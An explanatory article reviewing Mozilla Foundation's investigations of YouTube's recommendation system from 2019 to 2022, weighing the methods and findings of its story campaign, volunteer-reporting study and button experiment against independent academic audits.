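# Mozilla's research on YouTube recommendations and AI transparency under Mark Surman

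## Mozilla, Mark Surman and the first YouTube Regrets stories

The Mozilla Foundation is an American nonprofit organisation, best known for the web browser Firefox. In 2019 it began investigating how YouTube, the video site that Google owns, recommends videos to its users. It first collected personal stories from the public, followed in 2021 with a study of data that volunteers donated, and in 2022 reported a randomised experiment. In 2023 it surveyed people who build AI systems about transparency. Mark Surman, a Canadian activist for an open internet, led the foundation throughout. He co-wrote "Creating Trustworthy AI", the 2020 paper that set out Mozilla's programme for AI, but did not write these studies. He has argued for laws that would require technology companies to be transparent and to submit to independent audits.

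### The foundation and its interests

Netscape, the company behind an early web browser, started Mozilla as an open source project in 1998. The Mozilla Foundation followed in 2003. It owns the Mozilla Corporation, a taxable company that develops Firefox and helps fund the foundation's charitable work. Mozilla reported that in 2023 the foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from the Corporation and other Mozilla entities, more than twice the $7.8 million it received from donations, grants and government funding. Surman became the foundation's executive director in 2008 and its president in 2022. Nabiha Syed succeeded him as executive director in 2024, and he stayed on as president.

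Mozilla has a stake in how Google fares. Firefox competes with Google's browser, Chrome, so bad news about Google may benefit Mozilla. But Google also pays to be the default search engine in Firefox in many regions, and Mozilla depends on that money. In August 2026, during the American antitrust case over Google's search monopoly, Mozilla warned an appeals court that a ban on the payments might force it out of the browser market, according to TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026). Google, which owns YouTube, was therefore indirectly helping to fund an organisation that campaigned against YouTube's practices.

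Mozilla also advertised on YouTube. In October 2019 it disclosed that its marketing team kept its advertisements away from videos about news, politics, religion and several other subjects, because it did not fully trust YouTube's systems to keep them off unsuitable material. These interests conflict, and none of them determines whether a given finding is right, but they are a reason to examine the methods closely.

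### Why the foundation turned to AI

The YouTube work grew out of a change of direction that began in 2018, when the foundation's staff asked what concrete improvements to the internet they should pursue over the next three to five years. Surman wrote in March 2019 that they had considered a more ethical advertising economy, online harassment and the spread of biometric identification before settling on "better machine decision making". The foundation's board discussed the choice on 15 November 2018, according to an archive of the decision on Mozilla's wiki. By May 2019 Surman had switched to the term "AI". He conceded that it was overhyped but reasoned that Mozilla could hardly shape a debate in words that nobody else was using.

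Surman wanted Mozilla to focus on AI because he thought it was the next wave of computing and would determine what the internet became. Mozilla's own work on AI technology was modest, as he admitted in spring 2019, so its best chance of influence was through campaigns, fellowships and grants. In an August 2023 interview, Tech Brew's *Mozilla Foundation president on regulating Big Tech and AI*, he recalled that about five years earlier he and the board had seen that the web and privacy, Mozilla's traditional subjects, would no longer give the foundation the impact it needed. He also said that all of the roughly $30 million a year it spent on its nonprofit programmes had gone to AI for four or five years. The wiki archive gives a lower figure for the original plan, about 60% of the resources for what Mozilla calls movement building.

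From the start, Surman wanted to focus on consumer technology, including the large platforms. In July 2019 the board agreed on a long-term goal, which he announced the next month in Mozilla's *update digging deeper on trustworthy ai*. Mozilla considers AI trustworthy if it gives people agency and if those who build and deploy it are held accountable. Agency means that people have some control over what an automated system does to them or for them, and accountability means that a company faces real consequences when its system causes harm. When asked years later to explain agency, Surman gave the example of being able to tell YouTube's recommender that you want to see less of something (Matsakis, 2023, *Mozilla’s Mark Surman on what worries him about AI*). The August 2019 announcement already listed YouTube's recommendations among the summer's projects.

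### What outsiders could not see

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as videos, to show each user. It estimates which videos a person is most likely to choose and keep watching, and shows those. It bases the estimate on what that person has watched before and what people with similar histories went on to watch. Its designers have to choose how to measure success. Mozilla argued that the big platforms typically optimise for engagement, which includes clicks, viewing time and shares. Engagement is a flawed target because somebody who watches a video in horror may watch it for just as long as somebody who enjoys it. By Mozilla's account, recommendations drove 70% of all viewing time on YouTube, or 250 million hours a day.

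Anyone can see their own YouTube recommendations, but users with different histories get different ones. Only the company has the record of what it showed each user and what they did next. In 2019 researchers could see a video's public view count, but not how many of those views came from recommendations. YouTube offered an API, which lets outside programs request data, but it capped the number of requests, which made large studies difficult.

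One way around the difficulty is an algorithm audit, a study that infers how a system behaves from its inputs and outputs, or from inside access, and checks it against a standard. For YouTube, the standard might be its Community Guidelines, which set out what may be posted. Oddly, given what came later, Mozilla treated auditing as too narrow in its first demands, which called on YouTube to go beyond efforts to "audit the algorithm" and support social scientists who study how uploads, recommendations and communities affect one another.

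### The letter, the call for stories and the meeting

The timeline on Mozilla's *YouTube* web page starts in July 2019, when the foundation awarded a fellowship to Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, to support his investigations of AI systems, including YouTube's recommender. In early August Mozilla wrote to YouTube, urging it to work openly with independent researchers who were trying to measure the harm and find remedies. Much of the concern came from journalism. In a post that opened the campaign, Mozilla cited a New York Times investigation into recommendations of racist, misogynist and conspiracy videos, and complained that YouTube had given no evidence for its claim that it was dealing with them.

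Brandi Geurkink created the public campaign #YouTubeRegrets, according to her Mozilla staff profile. On 10 September, Mozilla began asking for stories through Twitter and emails to its newsletter subscribers around the world. It received hundreds in five languages over two weeks. Mozilla's *About YouTube Regrets* states that the foundation did not verify the stories, had no means of doing so, and used its own judgement to decide which to publish.

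According to the same page, Mozilla gave no specific guidance on what the stories should be about. It did leave the subject open, but its appeal showed anyone who answered what kind of plot it wanted. Republic World (2019) reproduced the text, which invites readers to imagine that they once searched at two in the morning for whether aliens built Stonehenge, and that their recommendations have been full of Roswell and the Illuminati ever since.

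Mozilla met representatives of Google and YouTube on 20 September, closer to six weeks after the letter than the "about a month" given in its October post. Mozilla asked whether YouTube would let independent researchers verify its claim to have halved the borderline content it recommended to users in the United States. "Borderline content" is YouTube's term for videos that come close to breaking its rules without doing so. Mozilla also asked what ongoing commitments YouTube would make so that researchers could study the problem and test the remedies.

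By Mozilla's account, YouTube's representatives acknowledged the problem. They described two remedies, removing videos that broke the Community Guidelines and recommending less borderline content, and indicated that they were working towards more openness. They did not hand over data, then or in the following weeks, and Mozilla complained that it had been given assurances with nothing to back them. It is unclear how much YouTube conceded at the meeting, because a later post listed by Mozilla, by Geurkink and Helena McDonald, congratulated the company on having "finally acknowledged" that its system suggests harmful content, as if it had not done so before.

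### What Mozilla asked YouTube to open

On 14 October Mozilla published its demands in full. It wanted a plan from YouTube's leadership with a timeline for working with researchers, and verifiable evidence for any claim of progress. It also made more exacting technical requests.

The largest was for a representative sample of public videos and channels, with the data attached to each:

- how often YouTube had recommended the video, how often people had viewed it, and how many of those views followed from a recommendation;
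- shares, upvotes and downvotes;
- the creator's name, the description and a transcript;
- notes such as the country of origin, whether anyone had reported the video or YouTube had considered removing it, and whether YouTube had stopped it from earning advertising money.

Mozilla also asked for data showing which videos are close together in the network that recommendations form, and how a video from outside reaches a community of viewers.

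Mozilla also wanted two simulation tools. The first would let researchers create accounts, give them an artificial viewing history and see what YouTube recommended. (A study that uses automated accounts in place of real users is called a sock puppet audit.) The second would take a video, or a sequence of views, and return the next recommendations, either on average worldwide or for some segment of videos. It would also work in reverse, showing which videos lead to a given video. Finally, Mozilla wanted YouTube to loosen the limits on its API and open a historical archive of videos for bulk analysis.

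With recommendation counts for a representative sample, a researcher could work out what share of all recommendations went to borderline videos, and whether that share had fallen by half. The research accounts would have helped with causes, because comparing two accounts whose histories differ by a single video shows how that video changes the recommendations. Mozilla objected to how widely the software spread videos that people had already posted, and did not ask YouTube to delete anything in particular.

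### The 28 stories and YouTube's reply

Mozilla published 28 of the stories on 15 October 2019. TNW's *Mozilla unveils 28 horror stories about YouTube’s recommendation algorithm* (2019) quoted several. A parent whose preschool son liked "Thomas the Tank Engine" videos found him watching a compilation with graphic train wrecks. Another person started with a boxing match, went on to street boxing and street fights, and ended up with videos of accidents and urban violence and "a horrible vision of the world". A third watched mostly mainstream music and occasionally a drag queen's confidence-building videos, yet the recommendations filled up with anti-LGBT material. These recommendations continued long after the viewer stopped watching the drag queen's channel.

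In an update to the TNW article, YouTube's spokesperson replied that the company had not seen the videos, screenshots or data and so could not properly review Mozilla's claims. The spokesperson added that YouTube had made more than 30 changes to recommendations since the start of the year, and that these had reduced watch time of recommended borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% in the United States.

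Mozilla had been disputing a 50% cut in recommendations of such content, but the spokesperson's figure was for watch time. Watch time could fall without any drop in recommendations if people clicked on borderline videos less often. YouTube also did not give the starting level, so it is hard to tell how much of this content people still watched after the halving, and the figure covered only one country. Still, the company had a point about Mozilla's stories, since it could not check them, though Mozilla could not check YouTube's percentage either.

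Mozilla called the stories "anecdotes, not rigorous data". If even a few are accurate, they show that such experiences occur. They would also help a researcher decide what to measure, since they describe different kinds of experience, such as a child straying from cartoons to gore, a gradual increase in violence, and hostile videos aimed at a group whose work the viewer enjoys.

The stories cannot show how common these experiences are. Most of the people who responded were Twitter followers or readers of a newsletter that had already warned them about recommender systems, and people with nothing to regret had no reason to write in. YouTube had around two billion users at the time, so Mozilla could have received a few hundred stories whether the problem was rare or widespread. Mozilla then published the stories it considered "most representative and alarming", though the most alarming stories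 may not be representative. The total is also uncertain, because Mozilla's entry on the Shorty Awards' *YouTube Regrets Reporter* page puts the number at more than 2,500, while the 2019 pages mention only hundreds.

Causes are even harder to establish. The parent did not see how the boy got from Thomas to the wrecks, and a recommendation, a search or a stray tap could have led him there. The boxing fan presumably chose at least some of the steps, and nobody knows what that person would have watched without YouTube's suggestions. The drag queen story is the best evidence of the three about the software because the viewer complained about the recommendations themselves, but it too lacks the history that produced them. Ashley Boyd, Mozilla's vice-president of advocacy, told TNW that the stories "accurately represent the broad problem" with the algorithm. That may be true, but 28 unverified accounts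 selected by Mozilla could not establish it.

Boyd's other, stronger argument was that outsiders couldn't study the stories more deeply because only YouTube had the data. Mozilla pressed the company for access for a year, TNW (2020) reported. It then built RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let volunteers supply some of the data.

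## The 2021 study of videos that volunteers regretted watching

Volunteers used RegretsReporter, an extension for Firefox and Chrome, to report YouTube videos they wished they had not watched. Mozilla released it to a group of testers on 22 July 2020 and to the general public that September. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) covers the reports volunteers sent up to 31 May 2021. Brandi Geurkink, who had created the 2019 campaign, wrote the study with a colleague, McCrosky.

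### How the extension worked

A volunteer who regretted a video clicked an icon in the browser and filled in a form. Mozilla then received the video's title, description, view count and link, and how the volunteer had reached it, such as through a recommendation, a search or a direct link. The volunteer could add a category, a comment and a severity rating, and could also send a trail of up to five YouTube pages they had visited in the previous five hours. Mozilla inferred the volunteer's country from their internet address.

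The extension also counted the videos each volunteer watched, without recording which ones, so that Mozilla could measure how common Regrets were, which was not possible with the 2019 stories. Mozilla used this count to calculate the Regret rate, the number of reported Regrets per 10,000 videos watched.

Many volunteers installed the extension and then never used it. Mozilla treated people as inactive after 56 days without a report and stopped counting their viewing, but counted all of it if they reported something later. It chose 56 days because 91% of the people who made a report did so within 56 days of installing the extension. The rule is defensible, but it raises the Regret rates, because someone who installed the extension in September and watched YouTube until May without reporting anything contributes only 56 days of viewing. The rule should matter less when Mozilla compares two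 rates, since it applies to both.

Mozilla also excluded two volunteers who had filed 231 and 109 reports. The next three most active volunteers had filed 65, 53 and 37, so including the top two could have skewed the results towards their tastes.

37,380 people installed the extension, but only 1,662 of them, about 4%, reported anything. They filed 3,362 reports from 91 countries, roughly two each. People who reported nothing still affect the results, because Mozilla's count of videos watched includes their viewing. The published rates imply that this count was between two and three million.

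### What people reported

As with the 2019 stories, Mozilla let volunteers decide what counted as a Regret. They reported election conspiracy theories, a sexualised parody of "Toy Story" and a video of distressing stories called "7 jokes ending in tragedy". Mozilla also convened experts on online harm, free expression and technology policy, who spent three months developing a scheme for classifying the videos, based on YouTube's Community Guidelines. Between 7 and 15 June 2021, 41 research assistants employed by the University of Exeter applied it to 1,141 reports, about a third of the total. They judged whether each video should be on YouTube, whether YouTube should recommend it and, if either answer was no, which guideline it might break.

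The assistants judged 12.2% of the videos unfit for YouTube to host or recommend (95% confidence interval 10.4 to 14.2%). The interval accounts for sampling error but not for errors of judgement, and Mozilla acknowledged that the assistants were not experts in identifying misinformation. Misinformation was the largest category, at about a third of the videos they classified when Covid-19 misinformation is included.

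By this standard, nearly nine in ten of the videos that volunteers regretted were acceptable. A person can still reasonably regret a video that breaks no rule. Mozilla adds on its *YouTube Regrets* web page that a regret sometimes emerges only after weeks or months of recommendations, which a report about a single video captures badly. But the 12.2% figure weakens the claim in Mozilla's press release (2021) that the recommended videos "often violate the platform's very own content policies". That figure even includes videos that the assistants would have let YouTube host but not recommend.

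Some of the videos certainly broke YouTube's rules. By 1 June 2021, 189 of the videos that YouTube had recommended to volunteers, about 9%, were no longer available. Together they had 160 million views when volunteers reported them. YouTube gave no reason why nearly 40% of the 189 were unavailable, and others were unavailable because of a copyright claim or because the uploader had withdrawn them, so 189 is not a count of violations. As in 2019, outsiders could not see how many of the views came from recommendations.

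### Recommendations compared with searches

Mozilla headed its central finding "The algorithm is the problem". News outlets picked up Mozilla's figure that 71% of the reports concerned videos YouTube had recommended. On its own, this figure shows little, because recommendations also accounted for about 70% of viewing time and so would produce about 70% of the Regrets even if people regretted recommended videos no more often than others.

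The argument depends on the comparison of rates. Volunteers reported 13.9 Regrets for every 10,000 recommended videos they watched and 9.6 for every 10,000 they found by searching. The rate for recommendations was therefore 45% higher, although the report says 40%. If the assistants' 12.2% figure for unfit videos also holds for regretted recommendations, about 1.7 of every 10,000 recommended videos that volunteers watched were both regretted and unfit by the assistants' standard.

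The true number of unfit videos is probably higher than the volunteers reported. YouTube's own estimate, the Violative View Rate, put views of videos that broke its rules at about 17 in every 10,000. Mozilla noted that its own figure of 13.9 was no higher and took that as some support for its idea of a Regret. But most Regrets broke no rules, so it is better to compare 17 with 1.7, the rate for Regrets that did. Unless the volunteers watched far fewer rule-breaking videos than other people, they must have left most of them unreported.

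Under-reporting on that scale is a problem for the comparison with searches. If volunteers reported one in ten of the search results they regretted but one in seven of the recommendations, that difference alone would produce nearly the whole gap. Such a difference is plausible, because they had installed a tool for investigating recommendations, and it is easier to blame YouTube for a video it suggested than for one you looked up yourself. Mozilla listed reporting bias and selection bias among the study's limitations. The volunteers were people willing to install a Mozilla extension, and the data probably came almost entirely from computers, because extensions do not work in mobile apps, a limitation that *A Browser Extension for in-place Signaling and Assessment of Misinformation* (2024) notes of its own tool.

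Even perfect reporting would not have shown whether YouTube's recommender was to blame. Hackett (2021), in *YouTube video recommendations stir regrets, Mozilla finds*, thought it unsurprising that people were less likely to regret videos they had searched for. Someone who searches knows roughly what they want, and people may search for songs and repair instructions but come across political commentary through recommendations. Some of the difference in regret might therefore appear with any recommender system, however well designed. Blaming YouTube's in particular would require knowing what the same people would have watched with a different system or none.

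Mozilla also found that Regrets gained views faster than the other videos in volunteers' trails, with a median of 5,794 views a day compared with 3,312. This is consistent with YouTube promoting regrettable material, but equally consistent with sensational videos being popular however people find them.

The report's methodology section is more cautious than its headings. According to that section, an observational study can establish what happened but not why, and Mozilla did not know why YouTube recommended a particular video to a particular person. Geurkink nevertheless said in the press release that YouTube should admit its algorithm "is designed in a way that harms and misinforms people". The rates are consistent with that claim but do not establish it.

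### Unrelated videos and non-English countries

When a volunteer had sent a trail of earlier videos, the research assistants also judged whether the regretted recommendation was related to them. They saw no connection in 43.3% of cases. One volunteer watched an Art Garfunkel music video, and YouTube then recommended a video attacking the moderator of a Trump debate. Another had been watching videos about the American military when YouTube recommended one about a man humiliating a feminist.

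Mozilla called such recommendations "unprovoked", but a trail of five pages is too short to show that. YouTube could have been responding to something the volunteer watched the week before, or to another member of the household. It may also use what people do elsewhere on the web. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, sent automated browsers to read news articles and then collected their YouTube recommendations. In Chrome, which allowed Google to track the visits, the recommendations resembled known false claims slightly more than before, but in Brave, a browser that blocks tracking, they did not. The results are preliminary and the shift was tiny (0.0134 on a similarity scale that runs up to 1), but a trail of YouTube pages would not reveal this kind of influence.

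The 43.3% also has no baseline, because Mozilla did not measure how often the recommendations that people enjoyed were unrelated to their recent viewing. That share could be just as high. Abrupt changes of subject may be common on YouTube. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) simulated viewing of the site's short videos and found that, for political topics, relevance to the topic dropped sharply right after the first recommendation.

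Regret rates differed more between countries than between recommendations and searches. Volunteers reported 17.5 Regrets per 10,000 videos (95% interval 16.8 to 18.3) in countries where English is not the main language, and 11.0 (10.4 to 11.7) in English-speaking countries. The rate exceeded 20 in Brazil, Germany and France. These intervals are about as narrow as they would be if every report were independent, but the people who reported did so twice on average, and a few did so dozens of times. The real uncertainty is therefore greater, though probably not by enough to account for the difference.

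The cause of the gap is less clear. YouTube introduced its measures against borderline content first in the United States and other English-speaking countries, which could explain it. But Mozilla acknowledged that people in different countries may also report videos or use the internet differently, and its German and American volunteers may have differed in other ways. Among the videos that the assistants judged unfit, 36% of those in other languages concerned the pandemic, compared with 14% of those in English. This difference is suggestive, but the assistants judged only about 139 videos unfit (12.2% of 1,141), a small number to divide by language.

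Later independent research also suggests that YouTube serves some language communities badly. In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) ran a sock puppet audit in Kyrgyzstan, where parents feared that YouTube was teaching their children Russian. Assistants from a university in Bishkek labelled the languages of 10,741 videos. YouTube favoured Russian, and accounts that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons tended to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than new accounts did. The audit measured language rather than harm, so it does not confirm Mozilla's 60% difference.

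### YouTube's reply and Mozilla's requests

YouTube responded on the day of publication. According to The Next Web's *YouTube recommends videos that violate the platform’s own policies, study finds* (2021), a spokesperson said the company had made more than 30 changes over the previous year to reduce harmful recommendations and that, as a result, "consumption of borderline content that comes from our recommendations is now significantly below 1%". YouTube also questioned Mozilla's definition of "regrettable" and objected that it could not review the findings because Mozilla had not shared the full data set. It said it was exploring ways to bring in outside researchers.

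The complaint about data was fair but limited. Mozilla had published the extension's code and its analysis code, but nobody could recalculate the rates without the reports. YouTube's own figure was even harder to check, because outsiders did not know which videos the company classed as borderline, how it measured consumption or what the 1% was a percentage of. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, noted that nobody had used behavioural data to independently evaluate YouTube's earlier claims of reductions.

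Both sides' numbers could be right, because one per cent is 100 in 10,000, far above the 1.7 in 10,000 that follows from Mozilla's data. "Below 1%" could still be a large amount. People watched about a billion hours of YouTube a day, and half of one per cent of that would be five million hours.

Mozilla's recommendations to YouTube mainly addressed this lack of information. The first was to allow independent audits, which Mozilla had treated as too narrow in 2019. It wanted researchers to be able to test the recommender system and see its source code, its training data and the measures it optimises. It also asked YouTube to define borderline content and publish how often it recommends such content, by country and by language. These figures would have helped to settle the question of non-English countries.

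The report also asked YouTube to let users exclude keywords, channels or data from other Google services, to let them turn off personalised recommendations without losing access to the site, and to assess the risks of its recommender system continuously. It made separate requests to lawmakers. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026), YouTube never disclosed whether it changed its algorithm in response.

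### Studies that separate the system from its users

Dai and colleagues consider RegretsReporter a good example of turning individual complaints into statistics. They compare such projects with VAERS, the American database of suspected vaccine side effects, where an unusual number of reports is a reason to investigate. Mozilla's rates should be read in much the same way. Academic researchers have since done some of this investigation, but mostly on political extremism, a much narrower subject than regret.

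The study by Chen and colleagues is the closest to Mozilla's in method and date. They too used a browser extension, between July and December 2020, so they observed much the same YouTube. But they paid their 1,181 participants, weighted the sample to resemble American adults, and automatically recorded what people watched and what YouTube recommended beside it, so the data didn't depend on anyone choosing to file a report. They counted a "rabbit hole" whenever someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. This happened in 0.01% of video visits and to 3% of participants. Subscribers accounted for most viewing of extremist channels. The researchers call their figure a lower bound, and their lists consist mainly of far-right American channels, so a Covid hoax or a gory cartoon from an unlisted channel would not have counted.

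Observing real people doesn't show what they would have watched without recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) estimated this using the viewing histories of 125 real people, about three-quarters of them consumers of far-right videos. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, which gave YouTube identical information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen. Each of the others followed a fixed rule, picking the top "up next" suggestion, a random video from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. Any difference in partisanship between the two kinds of viewing would come from the person's own choices.

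On average, the accounts that followed recommendations saw videos that were less partisan than those the real person had chosen, and the gap was widest for the most extreme viewers. This is evidence against blaming the algorithm for partisan viewing, at least since YouTube's changes in 2019. The study did not test whether recommendations increase viewing of scams, violence or medical misinformation, which made up much of what Mozilla's assistants objected to. It also covered only desktop viewing.

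Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) reported less reassuring results in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. They trained 100,000 sock puppets on videos with a particular political leaning, then had each one follow YouTube's suggestions. Problematic channels never supplied more than 2.5% of the recommendations, but over 32% of the accounts encountered at least one, and the proportion grew as the accounts kept watching. The researchers defined "problematic" broadly, including socialist and religious conservative channels as well as QAnon and white nationalist ones.

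These two findings are compatible. Haroon and colleagues showed what YouTube offers to an account that accepts its suggestions, whereas Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared those suggestions with what a person would have picked anyway. Recommendations can be milder than what an extremist would choose and still show a conspiracy video to a third of users. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), an audit of YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign, has the same limitation as the study by Haroon and colleagues. Its automated accounts started with no history and let autoplay choose four further videos, so it shows what YouTube offers a newcomer but not how that differs from what real viewers would choose.

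In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether slanted recommendations change people's political attitudes. They built an imitation of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, some participants got balanced recommendations and others got a selection in which three out of four videos shared the slant of the one they had just watched. The slanted selection changed what people watched but had little effect on their political attitudes. The sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and the researchers do not rule out effects from long exposure or on a few susceptible people. Mozilla's report opens with such a case, a depressed 13-year-old who, according to the report, joined the alt-right partly through YouTube's recommendations.

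*Consensus or conflict?*, a 2026 review, found that the evidence on recommender systems in general is more consistent with their narrowing what people see than with their enclosing people completely in a bubble. *Systematic review*, a 2022 review of YouTube studies, concluded that YouTube's recommender system "can facilitate pathways to problematic content". It added that YouTube restricted researchers' access, which they knew limited their methods.

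## The 2022 experiment on YouTube's controls and the 2023 survey of AI builders

Mozilla's 2021 study could not separate the effect of YouTube's recommender from users' habits. In 2022 Mozilla reported a randomised experiment, which can show cause and effect, on the narrower question of whether YouTube's buttons for rejecting videos change what it recommends afterwards. In 2023 Mozilla surveyed people who build AI systems about what their organisations disclose and why, information that outsiders cannot get from a system's outputs.

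### One button, six groups

YouTube users can click "Dislike", "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel", or remove a video from their watch history. In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested all four options. A new version of RegretsReporter put a "Stop Recommending" button on every video player and recommendation. Mozilla randomly assigned each volunteer in the experiment to one of six groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of the four signals, while in the control group it sent nothing. The sixth group had no button, so that Mozilla could separately test whether a button that was easier to use led people to give more feedback.

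People in the control group rejected videos just as the others did, so their later recommendations show what YouTube would have suggested without the signal. Because the signals were assigned at random, a difference between the groups too large to be due to chance must come from the signal.

Between 2 December 2021 and 26 June 2022, Mozilla collected usable data from 22,722 participants. Only 6,147 of them rejected a video, and they rejected 30,314 in all, about five each. The results for the buttons therefore depend on roughly 1,200 people in each of five groups.

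Mozilla paired each video a person rejected with every video YouTube later recommended to them. A pair counted as a bad recommendation if the two videos were too similar. For example, if someone rejected an anti-vaccine video and YouTube then recommended a cat video, a music video and another anti-vaccine video, that made three pairs, and the last was bad. The bad recommendation rate is the share of all pairs that were bad.

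Twenty-four graduate students from the University of Exeter judged 44,434 pairs. Mozilla hired them for 20 hours each, or about 40 seconds a pair. They followed a written policy that counted videos as similar for reasons such as a shared subject or political opinion. The policy left a lot to judgement. One participant rejected a Fox News clip about Justin Trudeau and later got a clip about transgender people from the same programme. Mozilla gives this as an example of a bad recommendation, but the person might have disliked the subject rather than the presenter. Such mistakes should be about as common in every group, so they affect the absolute rates more than the comparison between buttons.

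The 163 million pairs of videos were far too many for the students to analyse, so Mozilla used their judgements to train a model that estimates similarity from the videos' titles, descriptions, transcripts and channels. The model was about 93% accurate, according to Mozilla's *Sharing our machine learning model for YouTube video similarity*. That was not accurate enough to detect subtle differences between groups, so Mozilla relied on the students for those.

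### What the buttons prevented

Mozilla's web page summarising the study, *Does this button work?*, gives the share of bad recommendations that each button prevented. Tubefilter's *Does disliking a video keep it out of your YouTube recommendations?* (2022) gives the underlying rates.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendation rate | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 39% | – |
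| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |

The last column compares each group with the control group. "Don't recommend channel" lowered the rate from 39% to 22%, a drop of 17 points, or a little over 43% of the control group's rate. The other figures can be worked out the same way, allowing for rounding.

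These are percentages of video pairs. Tubefilter mistook them for percentages of people and wrote that 39% of participants in the control group received bad recommendations. The share of participants who did was probably much higher, since anyone who rejects a few videos and keeps using YouTube for months is likely to see something similar again.

The published rates, including the 39%, are for "high-risk" pairs, not all of YouTube's recommendations. The students mostly judged pairs that Mozilla had selected with an early version of the model. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the report's chapter on the experiment, gives the model's estimate for all pairs in the control group as about 2.3%. If "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations across all pairs too, the rate would fall to about 1.3%. Even 2.3% understates how often a user would notice a bad recommendation, because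 each new recommendation forms a pair with every video the person has already rejected, and it only has to resemble one of them to be annoying.

Mozilla says the comparison between groups is valid even though the absolute rates are unrepresentative. This is true if Mozilla sampled pairs the same way in every group and in proportion to how often they occurred. If it took similar numbers of risky pairs from each group, it would have underestimated the buttons' effect, because a button that works makes such pairs rarer. Participants could also still use YouTube's own controls, and any control group members who did would have lowered the baseline and made the buttons look less effective.

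The experiment supports the claim that even the best button prevented less than half of the bad recommendations. It contradicts a stronger claim on the summary page, where Mozilla reports that people feel the controls do not change their recommendations at all and adds, "They're right." All four controls changed recommendations, although two did so only slightly.

### YouTube's reply

YouTube objected to the standard. A spokesperson told The Verge, in a statement that 9to5Google reproduced, that "our controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. The spokesperson added that Mozilla had not considered how YouTube's systems work, and pointed to a programme that gives academic researchers access to data.

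The objection has some merit, because Mozilla counted a similar video from an unrelated channel as a failure even when the participant had only asked YouTube to drop one channel. Mozilla conceded that a single rejection doesn't have to suppress a topic forever, but argued that the controls should be effective because they were the only tools YouTube offered for preventing unwanted recommendations. It also wanted YouTube to label each control by its effect, with wording such as ["Block future recommendations on this topic"].

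Mozilla also tested whether "Don't recommend channel" stopped recommendations from the rejected video's channel. In the control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from that channel, compared with about 0.1% in the group whose button sent "Don't recommend channel". The button therefore stopped roughly three-quarters of these recommendations, much better than its 43% reduction in unwanted recommendations overall, but some still got through. Some participants may have returned to the channel through a search, leading YouTube to recommend it again, though Mozilla doubted that this explained every case.

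### Why a Michigan audit found a much larger effect

In August 2022, while Mozilla was preparing its report, researchers at the University of Michigan ran a sock puppet audit of the same controls, published as *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024). Each automated account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the American political left or the American political right. It then made 40 attempts to remove the topic, all with the same method. "Not interested", the weakest control in Mozilla's experiment, was the most effective, removing on average 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. For antitheism, the topic's share of the homepage fell from 42% to 2%. Deleting videos from the watch history removed 77% of the recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" removed only 49%.

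The two studies measured different things. A participant in Mozilla's experiment rejected about five videos, on any subject, over several months. In the Michigan study, an account clicked "Not interested" whenever its homepage showed a video from a list of channels on its topic, so YouTube received many consistent signals in a few hours. Forty attempts to remove a topic should have more effect than one click on one video.

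The accounts also watched no videos while they were clicking. Mozilla's participants kept using YouTube normally, and some probably watched videos like the ones they had rejected, which could have led the recommender to suggest more.

The 88% figure is for the homepage. In the sidebar beside a playing video, Liu and colleagues found no significant effect from any control. Mozilla also found the controls less effective in the sidebar, though its main figures combine the two locations. The video on screen may outweigh earlier feedback there.

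These differences can explain why the Michigan effect was larger, but they explain the reversed ranking less well. "Don't recommend channel" removes one channel at a time, and in the Michigan audit other channels on the same topic took its place, which would put this control at a disadvantage when the target is a whole topic. Yet in Mozilla's data it was still the best control when the rejected and recommended videos came from different channels. The Michigan audit was also small. It used five accounts for each combination of topic and method and collected ten homepage recommendations from each account at each stage, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

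The audit also complicates YouTube's defence that its controls are not meant to filter out topics. When an account used "Not interested" persistently, the button came close to removing a topic from the homepage. Few people would discover this on their own. In a survey of American adults that accompanied the audit, 44% did not know the button existed, and only 35% had heard of "Don't recommend channel".

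Results from Mozilla's sixth group suggest that a more visible button would increase feedback. Participants who saw "Stop Recommending" gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those who did not see it, but people varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant. When Mozilla excluded everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, the rates fell to 50 and 23, and the difference became significant. Excluding people according to the outcome is normally a bad idea, but here it probably removed more heavy users of the new button than other participants, which would make the estimate of the button's effect too low.

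A newer audit of TikTok supports the idea that later viewing can undo a rejection. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, copied one account's viewing history to several others so that they could compare different treatments of otherwise identical accounts. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested", a reduction of 84%. The researchers then had some accounts start watching the unwanted topic again. In many cases it returned, more often for accounts that had only skipped the videos than for those that had used the button. A recommender that responds to renewed viewing is not necessarily faulty, but someone trying to give up gambling videos might want their earlier instruction to count for more than a single lapse.

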